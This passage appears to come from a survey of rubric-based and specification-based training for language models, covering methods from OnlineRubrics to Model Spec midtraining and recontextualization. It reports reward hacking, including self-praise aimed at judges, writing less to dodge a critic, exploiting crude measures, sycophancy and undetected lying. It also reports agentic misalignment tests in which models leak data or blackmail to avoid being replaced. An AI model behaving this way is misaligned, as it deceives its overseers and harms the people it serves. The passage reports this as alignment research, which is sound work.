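They sampled up to 2,048 responses per prompt and kept the best score, an open-ended counterpart of pass@k. RuscaRL's policy stayed ahead of both the original model and the policy trained with grading alone, even at 2,048 samples. In Yue and colleagues' maths experiments, by contrast, the original models eventually overtook the trained ones. But RuscaRL's samples were scored by Qwen3-32B, the same model that had supplied its training rewards. Keeping the best of 2,048 scores makes it more likely that the judge set the kept score too high, and the policy may have learned to produce answers that the judge overrates.

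Zhou and colleagues also measured novelty, as the ratio of a response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the original model, averaged per token. The ratio was above 2 for 321 of 500 responses from RuscaRL and for 45 from the policy trained with grading alone. RuscaRL's median ratio was 2.19. Its mean was 5,425, but a single response accounts for 97% of that. A response can have a high ratio without using a new strategy. If the original model gave each token of a familiar answer a probability of 45% and the trained policy gives it 99%, the ratio is 2.2. New headings or phrases can also raise the ratio.

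They compared 16 responses to each prompt by shared phrases and by similarity of meaning. RuscaRL's responses became more varied early in training and then slowly less so, while diversity fell faster with grading alone. RISE-RL's responses to creative-writing prompts were 5.8% more diverse than the original model's, as measured by a language model that compared sets of six responses. It was told to look for "expression-level diversity", which is closer to style than to strategy. Huang and colleagues' main comparisons cover scores for each capability, and Rezaei and colleagues' cover scores and length.

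One of Zhou and colleagues' examples shows why the difference matters. A user feels sick every few hours, vomits after eating and wants to know how to stop it. The rubric has two criteria about seeking more information, worth 12 of its 45 positive points. The original model gave general advice and scored 0.29. After RuscaRL, the response was more complete and scored 1.00, but the passage that earned those 12 points doesn't ask the user anything. It says it's important to consider when the symptoms began and whether there is also fever or pain, before the response covers possible causes, remedies and emergency signs. The response is better, but one of the two criteria explicitly accepts either follow-up questions or a mention of what information would help, so the reward didn't favor asking.

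## How can a specification be improved while training runs?

A rubric author who had seen RuscaRL's answer about nausea could have rewritten the criterion so that only a real question to the user earned the points. But authors usually finish a rubric before training starts, when nobody knows what the policy will learn to do. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of policies that learn to praise their own answers. A sentence such as "The following advice is the most relevant" can convince a judge that the advice is relevant, and few people would think to write a penalty for it in advance.

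A rubric also becomes less useful for training as the policy improves. If a share p of the responses in a group meet a yes-or-no criterion with weight w, the standard deviation of the group's points on that criterion is w × √(p(1 − p)). For the four-point headache criterion about warning signs, this is 2.0 when half the responses list them, 1.3 when seven out of eight do, and zero when they all do. At zero, the criterion no longer affects the update, even if it is still the most important one in the rubric.

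Rezaei and colleagues give a formal reason for adding whatever is missing. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria, some of which are in the rubric. The update computed from the rubric then differs from the ideal one by at most:

√(E‖∇ log π‖²) × (sum of the absolute weights of the missing criteria)

The first factor measures how much response probabilities change when the parameters change. If the headache rubric lacked the criteria about painkillers (+2) and about naming one cause as certain (−5), the second factor would be 7 (2 + 5), and adding the criterion about certainty would reduce it to 2. This is only an upper limit, because a missing criterion that every response meets does no harm. The argument also assumes that each new criterion belongs to the true standard and has the right weight, and ensuring this is the difficult part.

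### Comparing responses at every step

Rezaei and colleagues' method, OnlineRubrics, looks for missing criteria in the responses themselves:

1. The current policy and a comparison model each write eight responses to a prompt. The comparison model is either the policy as it was before training or the policy from the previous step.
2. OpenAI's o3-mini reads the responses in eight pairs, one response from each model, and turns any differences that the rubric doesn't cover into weighted criteria. Its instructions forbid criteria that aren't based on one of the two responses.
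3. A second pass merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. GPT-4.1-mini grades the policy's responses on the old and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

The list of new criteria starts empty at every step, so nothing carries over to the next time the prompt comes up.

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 everyday prompts with human-written rubrics. The last four rows of the table show results with criteria added to those rubrics. The first column gives the policy's score on other prompts, whose human-written rubrics contain none of the new criteria.

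| Reward | Human-written rubrics | AlpacaEval win rate | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Holistic score | 58.8 | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 |
| Fixed human-written rubrics | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Plus general requirements, the same for every prompt | 59.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| Plus criteria from single responses | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
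| Plus comparisons with the starting policy | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| Plus comparisons with the previous policy | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

The biggest improvement over fixed rubrics is on AlpacaEval, from 46.4 to 55.0. But the judge in that test tends to score longer answers higher, and adjusting for length shrinks the same policy's lead from 8.6 points to 2.4. On the human-written rubrics, comparing two responses worked about as well as reading one at a time, although comparing did clearly better on Arena-Hard. In a second experiment, which used 1,864 expert prompts in science and maths, the better version of OnlineRubrics scored 38.1% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 36.2% for fixed rubrics, a difference of about four questions.

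### Keeping the criteria that separate responses

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to search the web and scientific papers and write long reports with citations. A rubric for such a report is hard to write in advance, because the rubric writer would have to know what the searches will find. They therefore ran a search for each question before training and gave the results to GPT-4.1, which wrote a first set of criteria that they used throughout training.

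At each step, GPT-4.1 also reads all the policy's reports on a question, along with the material the policy found, and adds a few criteria to the rubric. Some reward a strength that the rubric doesn't cover yet, and others penalise a fault, such as copying passages word for word to make the citations look accurate. After grading, the method deletes any added criterion on which all the reports got the same score. It ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps only the highest.

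Shao and colleagues illustrate the process with a deliberately poor rubric. They trained Qwen3-8B, without search tools, on a single prompt that asked for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model looks up documents before it answers. The rubric began with one criterion: "The response should mention the first paper that proposed RAG." A single sentence can satisfy this, whatever else the survey contains, and some responses included Python code. When the rubric could change, it gained penalties for irrelevant code, and code became rarer than in a run that used only the initial criterion. Because the comparison uses one prompt and a deliberately poor rubric, it shows how the process works but not how often real training needs it.

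In the full experiments, leaving out the added criteria lowered the average score on three benchmarks by up to two points, and the gap grew as training went on. Reinforcement learning raised the model's average on four benchmarks from about 54 to 65.6, so most of the improvement probably didn't depend on revising the rubric. The initial search also helped. After 500 steps with fixed criteria, a policy trained with rubrics based on search results averaged 56.7, compared with 55.6 for rubrics written from the model's memory and 54.8 for one general instruction.

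The rule for deleting criteria can remove those that reward rare strategies. Suppose one of eight responses to the headache question asks about painkillers, and the rubric writer adds a criterion that rewards the question, which could correct the original author's oversight. If the policy still asks in only 1% of its responses the next time the prompt comes up, there is a 92% chance that none of the eight will ask. All eight would then score zero on the criterion, and the method would delete it, just as it deletes one that every response meets. The method would also delete a penalty for Python code once responses stopped including it, and the rubric writer would have to notice the fault again if it came back.

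### Learning from the best responses

OnlineRubrics and DR Tulu compare whatever the policy has just written, which may be mediocre. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues compare excellent responses instead. For the optimal policy under a KL penalty, they also calculated what errors at the top of the ranking cost. Suppose we rank all the starting policy's responses from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). If the rubric spreads its scores evenly, the trained policy's win rate against the starting policy is:

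win rate = ∫₀¹ q(u) × exp(u/β) du / (β × (exp(1/β) − 1))

Here u is the rank that the rubric gives a response, and q(u) is that response's true rank. With β = 0.1, the exponential factor puts 63% of the trained policy's probability on the tenth of responses that the rubric ranks highest, and less than 1% on the bottom half. Mistakes at the two ends therefore have very different costs:

| How the rubric ranks responses | Win rate |
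|---|---|
| Correctly | 90.0% |
| Worse half in reverse order, better half correctly | 89.8% |
| Better half in reverse order, worse half correctly | 59.5% |

The formula doesn't allow for ties, and real training stops short of the optimum. The result still explains why a criterion that only catches poor answers loses its value as training goes on.

Excellent responses are rare in the starting policy's own output, so Zhang and colleagues collected responses from stronger models. Each round of revision uses the two that score highest under the current rubric. One medical rubric had given two strong answers the same score. The revision added a criterion that the answer must say urgent imaging is needed to confirm the diagnosis, and only one of the two answers had said so. Zhang and colleagues finish all this before reinforcement learning begins, but developers could repeat these rounds at intervals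 during training.

On pairs of strong responses, the initial rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time, and agreement rose to 49.2% after four rounds with strong responses. (Ties count as errors, so a figure below 50% isn't necessarily worse than guessing.) On weaker pairs, agreement rose less, from 66.2% to 68.9%. The trained policy improved on finance questions as well as the health questions described earlier. Its win rate on finance questions against a reference model rose from 37.2% with the initial rubrics to 49.6% with rubrics from four varied pairs of strong responses.

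The revised rubrics also stayed useful for longer. In extended runs on health and finance, policies trained with the initial rubrics, or with rubrics revised only once, improved quickly and then rapidly got worse. Policies trained with the most thoroughly revised rubrics began to decline only late in training. Better rubrics written in advance can evidently delay the decline, but these didn't prevent it.

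### A critic that looks for one mistake

A judge with a long rubric spends much of its time rechecking criteria that the model's responses already met. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) instead trains a second language model, the critic, to find the criterion that a response is most likely to fail. An outside check then decides whether the critic is right. If it is, training rewards the critic and makes the response less likely, and if not, training does the opposite.

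The mathematical idea is simple. A response that has to meet every criterion is correct only if it passes the one it is most likely to fail. Writing R for the result of a check, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the objective is:

maximise over policies the minimum over critics of E[R(prompt, response, critic's criterion)]

A perfect critic would make this equivalent to checking everything. Real critics are imperfect, so Wu and colleagues train the two models in turn, using DPO for both.

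The method was tested on short biographies. The policy writes ten versions for each person, the critic picks out four suspicious facts in each, and an automatic fact-checker looks them up in Wikipedia. The main comparison is with FactTune-FS, an existing method that checks every fact. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B when it wrote eight sentences about each of 50 people who weren't in the training set.

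| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| ArmoRM, a reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
| FactTune-FS | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

RLAC was slightly more accurate than checking everything and needed less than a fifth as many checks, but it works only if the critic keeps learning. With a four-billion-parameter model, the share of correct facts was slightly higher with a frozen critic than with a trained one (82.5% against 81.7%), but the biographies contained 17.8 correct facts instead of 21.6 because the policy had learned to avoid objections by writing less. By the end, only about 19% of the frozen critic's objections were correct, compared with about 40% of the trained critic's. The frozen critic was doing little better than choosing facts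 at random, since 17.5% of all the facts in that policy's test biographies were wrong.

For programming tasks, the critic proposes test cases that a program might fail. Over three rounds, the share of tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% with a frozen critic but stayed above 39% with a trained one. Training the critic had little effect on the policy, which solved 93.3% of problems on the coding benchmark HumanEval, compared with 92.1% with the frozen critic, a difference of two problems.

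RLAC needs something like Wikipedia or a test program to check a critic's objections. A critic could object that an answer about headaches sounds alarming, but you couldn't check that in a reference work. The all-or-nothing objective also suits facts better than advice, since a good answer shouldn't lose all credit for leaving out a headache diary.

### Training one model to answer and to write rubrics

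In OnlineRubrics and DR Tulu, the model that writes the new criteria never learns from the results. *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains the policy to write both the responses and the criteria. For each prompt, the policy writes eight responses, then reads them and writes four alternative sets of new criteria. A frozen copy of the starting model rejects criteria that are wrong, redundant or unsupported by the prompt. A larger frozen model, GPT-OSS-120B, grades the responses on the rest.

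Both kinds of output earn rewards and contribute to the same update. For a set of criteria, the reward is roughly:

agreement with the other sets + share of valid criteria + share of criteria that separate the responses − penalties for length

Agreement is the correlation between one set's scores for the eight responses and the average scores from the other sets. It replaces the correct answer that a maths problem would have. Guan and colleagues contrast this with RLCER, which also trains one model in both roles but rewards criteria for how well they predict a correct final answer.

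Each prompt has a fixed original rubric and a memory of up to ten new criteria. The method removes a new criterion once every response satisfies it, but has no rule for removing one that no response satisfies yet. A criterion about painkillers could therefore stay in memory until another response included a question about them, unless newer criteria replaced it first.

Guan and colleagues compared this with fixed rubrics and with revisions from a frozen model the same size as the policy. The scores below are averages over five benchmarks in medicine, writing and science, from three training runs per method. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no part in training, judged the responses.

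| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3 | 54.5 |
| Fixed rubrics | 52.9 | 59.1 |
| Revisions from a frozen model | 53.2 | 59.1 |
| EvoRubric | 56.3 | 61.1 |

Revising the rubric with a frozen eight-billion-parameter model had almost no effect, so changing the criteria during training isn't enough on its own. On HealthBench, the smaller policy scored 38.9 with fixed rubrics and 39.5 with that model's revisions. It scored 42.3 with revisions from GPT-4.1, a stronger model, and 45.1 with EvoRubric. When Guan and colleagues removed the reward for criteria that distinguish between responses, the score fell back to 38.9.

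The difference was smaller when human annotators compared answers to 50 medical prompts in a blind test. They preferred EvoRubric's answer overall in 48% of cases and the answer from the policy with GPT-4.1's revisions in 38%. They found EvoRubric's answers more concise and relevant, but more often found the other policy's answers complete.

EvoRubric also helps when it starts from rubrics written by physicians. Keeping those rubrics fixed gave a HealthBench score of 41.8, and letting EvoRubric add to them raised it to 44.6. EvoRubric reached 45.1 when it started from model-written rubrics, so revision seems to have made up for the weaker start.

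### Can a revision contradict the original?

Adding a sensible criterion can make training prefer a response that is worse by the original rubric. Suppose one headache answer lists the warning signs (four points out of ten) and another omits them but advises an appointment (three points). A revision adds five points for explaining that painkillers can cause headaches, which only the second answer does. The first answer's score falls from 0.40 to 0.27 and the second's rises from 0.30 to 0.53, so training now favours the answer that leaves out the warning signs.

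AutoSpec, a method for control tasks, prevents this kind of conflict because its specifications are logical formulas. It refines a formula only in ways that guarantee any behaviour satisfying the new version also satisfies the old one. For example, "reach the exit without touching a wall" could become "go through the doorway, then reach the exit, without touching a wall". A robot that completes the new task has also completed the original one, and the doorway gives it an intermediate goal to learn from.

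A rubric in ordinary language lacks this guarantee for two reasons. First, its score is usually a sum, so points for a new criterion can make up for failing an old one. Developers could instead require a response to meet every criterion, but they would lose the partial credit that makes rubrics useful early in training. Second, a judge has to interpret a criterion such as "explains when to seek urgent care", and may do so differently once the surrounding criteria change, whereas a program can check whether a robot touched a wall. Even AutoSpec's guarantee only goes back to the original formula, so if that formula doesn't mention people standing in the doorway, the refined version may not protect them either.

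### Who checks the new criteria?

| Method | Writes new criteria | Checks or selects them | Grades responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OnlineRubrics | o3-mini | A second pass, for duplicates | GPT-4.1-mini |
| DR Tulu | GPT-4.1 | A rule based on the spread of scores | GPT-4.1-mini |
| *Chasing the Tail* | GPT-4.1 | No separate check | GPT-4.1-mini |
| RLAC | The critic | A fact-checker or program tests | The same check |
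| EvoRubric | The policy | A frozen copy of the starting model | GPT-OSS-120B |

None of these methods has a person approve the criteria before the policy learns from them, so a criterion can reward an error that looks like an improvement. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a rubric for a question about how to detect carbon dioxide, which awards points for saying that the gas turns limewater milky. One response adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which they describe as a desirable detail that the rubric overlooks. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion that rewarded this detail would teach the policy a mistake.

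Guan and colleagues had three experienced annotators examine the criteria left in memory at the end of training for 20 medical prompts. The annotators found 8 of 157 criteria (5%) invalid when training used the frozen checker, compared with 75 of 192 (39%) when it did not. Of those 75, 30 conflicted with medical facts. The policy trained without the checker scored 47.8 on LLMEval-Med, a Chinese medical test, down from 49.3 before training. On HealthBench it scored only two points below the full method, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark could have missed most of the damage.

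Agreement between several rubrics is a weaker safeguard because the same model wrote them all. If all four sets reward an answer for naming a single diagnosis confidently, their scores agree perfectly and the reward for agreement is highest. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that consensus doesn't establish correctness.

Choosing criteria by the spread of their scores can also favor ambiguous ones. Suppose a criterion is so ambiguous that the judge marks it at random. About half the responses will pass, which gives the largest spread a yes-or-no criterion can have. DR Tulu's ranking would put it above a clear criterion that seven out of eight responses meet. Shao and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

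The risk of drift is greatest if one model writes the criteria, answers the prompt and judges the result. Suppose it slightly overrates confident answers. Training makes its answers to the headache question more confident, its next criteria may reward "a clear diagnosis", and it judges the new answers to be better. Nothing in the loop would correct this bias. Wu and colleagues tested an extreme case by replacing the fact-checker's verdicts with random ones. The four-billion-parameter policy's accuracy fell to 60.7%, slightly below its 61.9% before training.

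Using the same model in several roles isn't always harmful. Shao and colleagues replaced both GPT models with frozen copies of Qwen3-8B, the model they started training from. After 1,000 steps, the policy averaged 58.3 across four benchmarks, compared with 59.6 when they used the GPT models. Both runs started from an average of 54.5, calculated from the individual benchmark scores (the paper reports 53.9). But about five-sixths of the improvement with Qwen3-8B came from one benchmark, which also scores citations, and the policy had a separate reward for citations during the first 650 steps. Because the copies were frozen, this experiment doesn't show what would happen if the judge changed along with the policy.

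Developers could have experts check the criteria between rounds of training. At the rate in Guan and colleagues' sample, 3,000 prompts would have about 23,600 new criteria in memory. If each took a minute to check, a full review would take nearly 400 hours. Spot checks would take far less time and could still allow developers to stop a bad run, since a sample of 20 prompts was enough to reveal the difference between 5% and 39% invalid criteria.

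The training reward can't replace such checks, because an average of 0.6 means something different once the criteria have changed. Rezaei and colleagues measured progress on fixed, human-written rubrics, and Guan and colleagues plotted scores on each prompt's original rubric. Fixed rubrics can also miss faults that their writers didn't foresee. Shao and colleagues found that the runs with the highest training reward weren't always the best on outside benchmarks, and suspect that the policies had partly learned the preferences of the judge used in training.

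## Can a standard be taught once instead of being attached to every example?

A developer could write one general document about how the model should behave and teach it to the model once, instead of writing and checking a rubric for every prompt. The training prompts would still have no rubrics, but what the model had learned from the document would shape what it learned from them. Suppose the preferred answer to the headache question begins with a question about painkillers. A model that has learned the principle "find out what's wrong before giving advice" can treat this answer as an example of it. Without the principle, the same answer could teach the model to mention painkillers more often, or to begin every reply with a question.

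GPT-4o became sycophantic even though OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, so writing the document isn't enough. Developers also have to decide at which stage of training to use it.

### Two earlier uses of a general document

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced people's judgements about harmfulness with short written principles, 16 for each of two training stages. In the first stage, a model answers a harmful request, then criticises and rewrites its answer four times, each time using a principle drawn at random. The developers then fine-tune a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model chooses between two responses according to another randomly drawn principle, such as choosing the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The developers combine these choices with people's choices about helpfulness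 to train a reward model for reinforcement learning.

The principles affect which answers the policy learns from, but the training examples don't contain them. The fine-tuning data has only requests and answers, and the reward model learns which response won but not which principle decided it. By the time reinforcement learning starts, the standard is again stored in the reward model's parameters, although anyone can still read the list of principles it came from.

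The first stage was partly meant to make acceptable answers more common, so that reinforcement learning in the second stage would need less exploration. Bai and colleagues expected more principles to produce more varied answers, which would help further, but they didn't measure this. The number of principles had no clear effect on harmlessness scores.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from 2024, puts the relevant rules in the prompt while a model reasons about a request and answers it. The developers then remove the rules and fine-tune the policy on the reasoning and the answer, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. During reinforcement learning, a judge given the rules scores the policy's answers. This resembles rubric scaffolding, but the rules in the prompt are general ones for a type of request.

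### Identical examples, different values

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) introduces the specification earlier, in a stage between pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and fine-tuning on ordinary example conversations. In this stage, the model trains on many synthetic documents that discuss its specification and the reasons behind it. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to act on what it has learned.

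Li and colleagues, from Anthropic and its fellows programme, demonstrated the method with cheese. They wrote two specifications that gave different reasons for preferring cheeses such as cream cheese to Brie. One reason was that affordable, accessible things are better, and the other was a preference for American culture. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

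The two models then expressed different values on other subjects. The first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The cheese conversations were consistent with either value, and also with liking cream cheese for no further reason, so they could not establish which lesson the model should learn. A preference dataset is ambiguous in the same way when it records that an answer to the headache question won but not why.

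The documents might have changed the models' values directly, however, without affecting how they interpreted the cheese conversations. Li and colleagues checked this by training models on the documents but not on the cheese conversations, and these models showed the intended values less strongly. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and calculated the part of the effect that requires both:

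(both − cheese only) − (documents only − neither)

Each term is the share of answers that express the value. Suppose the shares are 75% with both cheese training and the documents, 45% with cheese training only, 55% with the documents only, and 40% with neither. The documents add 30 points after cheese training but only 15 without it, so the combined effect is the difference, 15 points. If the documents added 15 points in both cases, the combined effect would be zero.

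Of the twelve results (two values across six models), six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were statistically indistinguishable from zero. For Llama, the effect was 16 points for pro-American values and −4 for affordability, though the −4 could have been chance. Mistral-Nemo showed nearly the opposite pattern, with 1 point for pro-American values and 20 for affordability. Baines and colleagues had to reconstruct some of the data and scoring code and trained each model only once, whereas Li and colleagues averaged over four runs. The examples are consistent with more than one lesson, and documents don't reliably determine which one a model learns.

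### Can documents prevent serious misbehaviour?

Li and colleagues also tested the method on agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent takes unethical actions to protect itself or its goals. In the test, the model manages a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data. The specification explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The example conversations were single exchanges with a user, so they looked very different from the test.

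| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then the same conversations | 5% | 7% |

The figures are average rates of misaligned actions. The middle row is based on the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment. Baines and colleagues tested the released models themselves and got similar results, with 3% and 11% in the bottom row.

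With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B also needed only about one-fortieth as many conversations to reach a given misalignment rate. But with many conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B's misalignment rate came close to zero with or without the documents. The documents may therefore be most useful when good examples are scarce, though the test was by then too easy to show any remaining difference.

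Explaining the rules helped too. Li and colleagues compared a specification containing five bare rules with two longer versions, one that explained the reasons for the rules and one of the same length that added detailed subrules. Both longer versions reduced misalignment. Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted safety rules to justify harmful actions 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. Rubrics usually leave out explanations. For example, a grader may be given the item "Asks how often the person takes painkillers" without being told that overusing painkillers can cause headaches.

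Anthropic used related methods on its Claude models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of a model resisting temptations much like those in the tests. This reduced misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When they generated the examples with an extra instruction that encouraged ethical reasoning, then removed the instruction before training, the rate fell to about 3%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

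Google DeepMind tried a similar approach on Gemini 3 Flash. Fine-tuning on synthetic conversations improved results on all of its alignment tests, and midtraining improved most of them. But the researchers spent weeks on failed attempts at midtraining, and it often severely damaged the model's other abilities. Early models could list the desired traits but did not reliably show them in conversation.

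### How later training can undo the lesson

Baines and colleagues tested how well a model retains the lesson when it is trained on examples that conflict with it. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. One model learned from documents about dispatchers who follow a charter that requires them to choose the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year. Another learned from documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then fine-tuned both models on 8,192 examples in which the two motives led to the same choice, and tested them on cases where the motives conflicted. In a second version, they replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive.

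| Motive in the documents | Follows it after ambiguous examples | Follows it after 2% conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

The model that now followed the charter only 13% of the time still endorsed it in conversation about as often as before. A developer who only asked the model about its values would have missed the change in its behavior.

Annotators disagree on far more than 2% of examples, so preference data can easily contain a 2% minority that conflicts with the written standard. The comparison isn't exact, because all 164 conflicting examples favoured the same side, while annotators' mistakes may partly cancel out. But both motives also weakened when 10% of the examples favoured each side and the other 80% were ambiguous.

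The results on agentic misalignment were less fragile. When 2% of the conversations contradicted the specification, Qwen2.5-32B's misalignment rate rose from 6% to 31% if it had trained on the documents, but reached 65% if it had not. At 20%, the rate with the documents was 67%, the same as before any training. Li and colleagues' own test had suggested greater resistance, but its curve had little room to rise because it started at about 50% misalignment. They reported 5% elsewhere for the same condition.

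Reinforcement learning may also weaken the effect. Baines and colleagues trained Gemma-4-26B on the ambiguous voyages. The documents increased charter-following by 34% after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8% after a form of GRPO. When the model could reason before choosing, it often considered the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, but still picked the more profitable crew.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a similar loss. The researchers trained three versions of a model the size of o4-mini: one on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs behaving well, one on the same number about AIs behaving badly, and one on neither. After further training on maths, coding and reasoning, the models still differed on questions resembling the documents. On tests of agents, their average scores didn't differ significantly.

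Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of constitutional documents lasted through reinforcement learning. One likely reason is that their tasks rewarded harmless behaviour, which reinforced the documents, while OpenAI deliberately left out safety training. OpenAI's documents also described fictional scenarios rather than a specification. If a reward model favours confident diagnoses, documents about honest uncertainty may have little effect by the end of training.

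### Describing how each example was graded

Developers often can't remove the faults in their graders, but they may be able to describe those faults. Evaluation Conditioned Training (ECT) labels each training prompt with a description of how the response will be graded. The grading varies between examples, so the label does too. When the model is in use, developers write a label that describes a better grader than any they had during training.

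For the headache question, one label might read "The grader has no medical training and will skim the answer", and another "The grader is a doctor with five minutes". When the model is deployed, the label could describe a specialist with unlimited time. The labels put some of the hidden context into the prompt, so the policy can learn which preferences go with which grader.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B on about 1,900 short news articles, each labeled with one of four political slants, from strongly left to strongly right. They trained a second model with the labels shuffled so that they didn't predict the slant, and a third with ordinary fine-tuning. They then asked the models for unbiased articles on 200 new topics. They gave the first two models a label for an unbiased grader, which neither had seen in training.

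Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the articles. The ECT model's bias scores were 53.9% lower than the ordinary fine-tuned model's and 41.8% lower than the shuffled-label model's. The second comparison matters more because both models had a label asking for an unbiased article, but only the ECT model had learned what the labels meant. It was less biased than the shuffled-label model on 60.5% of topics. None of the ECT model's articles failed a check for objectivity, compared with 23% for shuffled labels and 27% for ordinary fine-tuning.

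But the original model, before training on any biased articles, had a low average bias of 2.25 out of 10 and passed the objectivity check 97.5% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that ECT was recovering an ability that the biased training had damaged. They left the original model out of the main comparison to imitate a developer whose only data is biased. That is a reasonable set-up, but it doesn't show that ECT can make a model better than it was before the biased training.

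The second experiment used reinforcement learning to train a seven-billion-parameter model that checked users' answers to one-digit additions. A label gave the grader's "suggestibility", and the higher it was, the more reward the model earned for agreeing with a wrong answer. Training covered only the upper two-thirds of the suggestibility scale. At 0%, the ECT model agreed with wrong answers less often than models with shuffled labels or no labels. This result depended heavily on adjustments to the training, and agreement rose slightly again near 0%.

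Both experiments used small models and artificial faults that a short label could describe almost perfectly. Real annotators have faults that nobody has noticed, and these can't be included in a label. The researchers accept that a policy could exploit whatever a label gets wrong, but argue that describing a grader accurately is easier than building a perfect one. A policy might also ignore a label that describes an implausibly good grader, because no such grader appeared in training.

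### Sampling and training under different instructions

Recontextualization changes the instruction between writing a response and learning from it. Suppose a reward model sometimes fails to notice lies:

1. The policy writes responses to a prompt that includes "Be honest to the user".
2. The reward model scores them as usual.
3. The developer replaces the instruction with a more permissive one, such as "Lie to the user", and updates the policy as if it had written the responses to that prompt.

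Recontextualization adds permission to misbehave to the prompt before the update, so that a bad habit won't spread to ordinary prompts. If an honest response scores well, the policy learns to be honest even when the prompt invites it to lie. If the reward model misses a lie, the policy learns to lie only when told to. Rubric scaffolding also changes the prompt before the update, but it removes helpful text so that a good habit will appear without it.

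In one experiment, users told GPT-4.1-mini how they would measure its answer, for instance by looking for keywords, and the reward depended only on that crude measure. Ordinary training made the model exploit the measure more, while recontextualization made it exploit the measure less than it had before training. A general instruction to "overfit" to the measure worked better than one that named the specific cheat, so developers may not need to know exactly what is wrong with their reward. The two steps needed different instructions, because using the same one in both increased cheating, even when that instruction discouraged it.

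In another experiment, researchers deliberately included points for sycophancy in the reward. Recontextualization produced answers of about the same quality as ordinary training, but with less sycophancy.

Recontextualization reduced deception when the reward came from a model trained with a detector that caught 70% of lies. This third result is harder to interpret because the researchers later found that random instructions worked about as well. Changing the prompt had moved many of GRPO's probability ratios outside the allowed range, so those responses dropped out of the update. The smaller updates may explain the benefit, and the researchers now recommend calculating the ratio differently.

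Recontextualization also has drawbacks. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, ordinary training reduced deception from 11.2% to 4.4%, while recontextualization reduced it only to 6.0%. In several experiments, models trained with recontextualization also became somewhat worse at following instructions, perhaps because they had learned from honest answers to prompts that told them to lie. It was also harder to get them to misbehave on request, which is a problem for anyone who needs to test them.

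### How general documents compare with rubrics

Unlike a rubric, a general document can apply to a prompt that nobody foresaw, but this coverage is uneven. In Baines and colleagues' experiment, the documents included all seven clauses of a charter, but the examples required only five. The largest model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model without the documents. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%.

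Training on some rules can even weaken a model's use of others. Baines and colleagues also wrote documents about "Python 4", an invented programming language, then trained models on examples that used four of its unusual rules. After about 1,000 examples, the largest model's use of those rules rose from 76% to 91%, but its use of four other rules, which appeared only in the documents, fell from 75% to 50%. Training could similarly weaken a model's use of some principles in a constitution if the prompts rarely call for them.

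Rubrics use weights to settle conflicts between criteria. A general document can explain how to weigh principles against each other. Google DeepMind's most successful document did, though the researchers didn't test whether this was why it worked better. Constitutional AI drew one principle at random for each comparison. If the principles conflicted, the reward model would learn a compromise, as it does when annotators have different preferences. This was probably a minor problem for Bai and colleagues, because all their principles concerned harmlessness and many were similar. They found that using several principles made the reward model more robust.

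General standards are also less precise, and a policy can apply them where they don't belong. Google DeepMind wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a question was unclear, and generated examples of it doing so. The model began asking for clarification all the time, even in response to "What is 1+1?". Each example was reasonable, but together they taught the model always to ask. Training on the headache interview could go wrong in the same way, unless the data also includes questions that need an immediate answer. Similarly, when Constitutional AI training went on too long, the policy answered many harmful requests with stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

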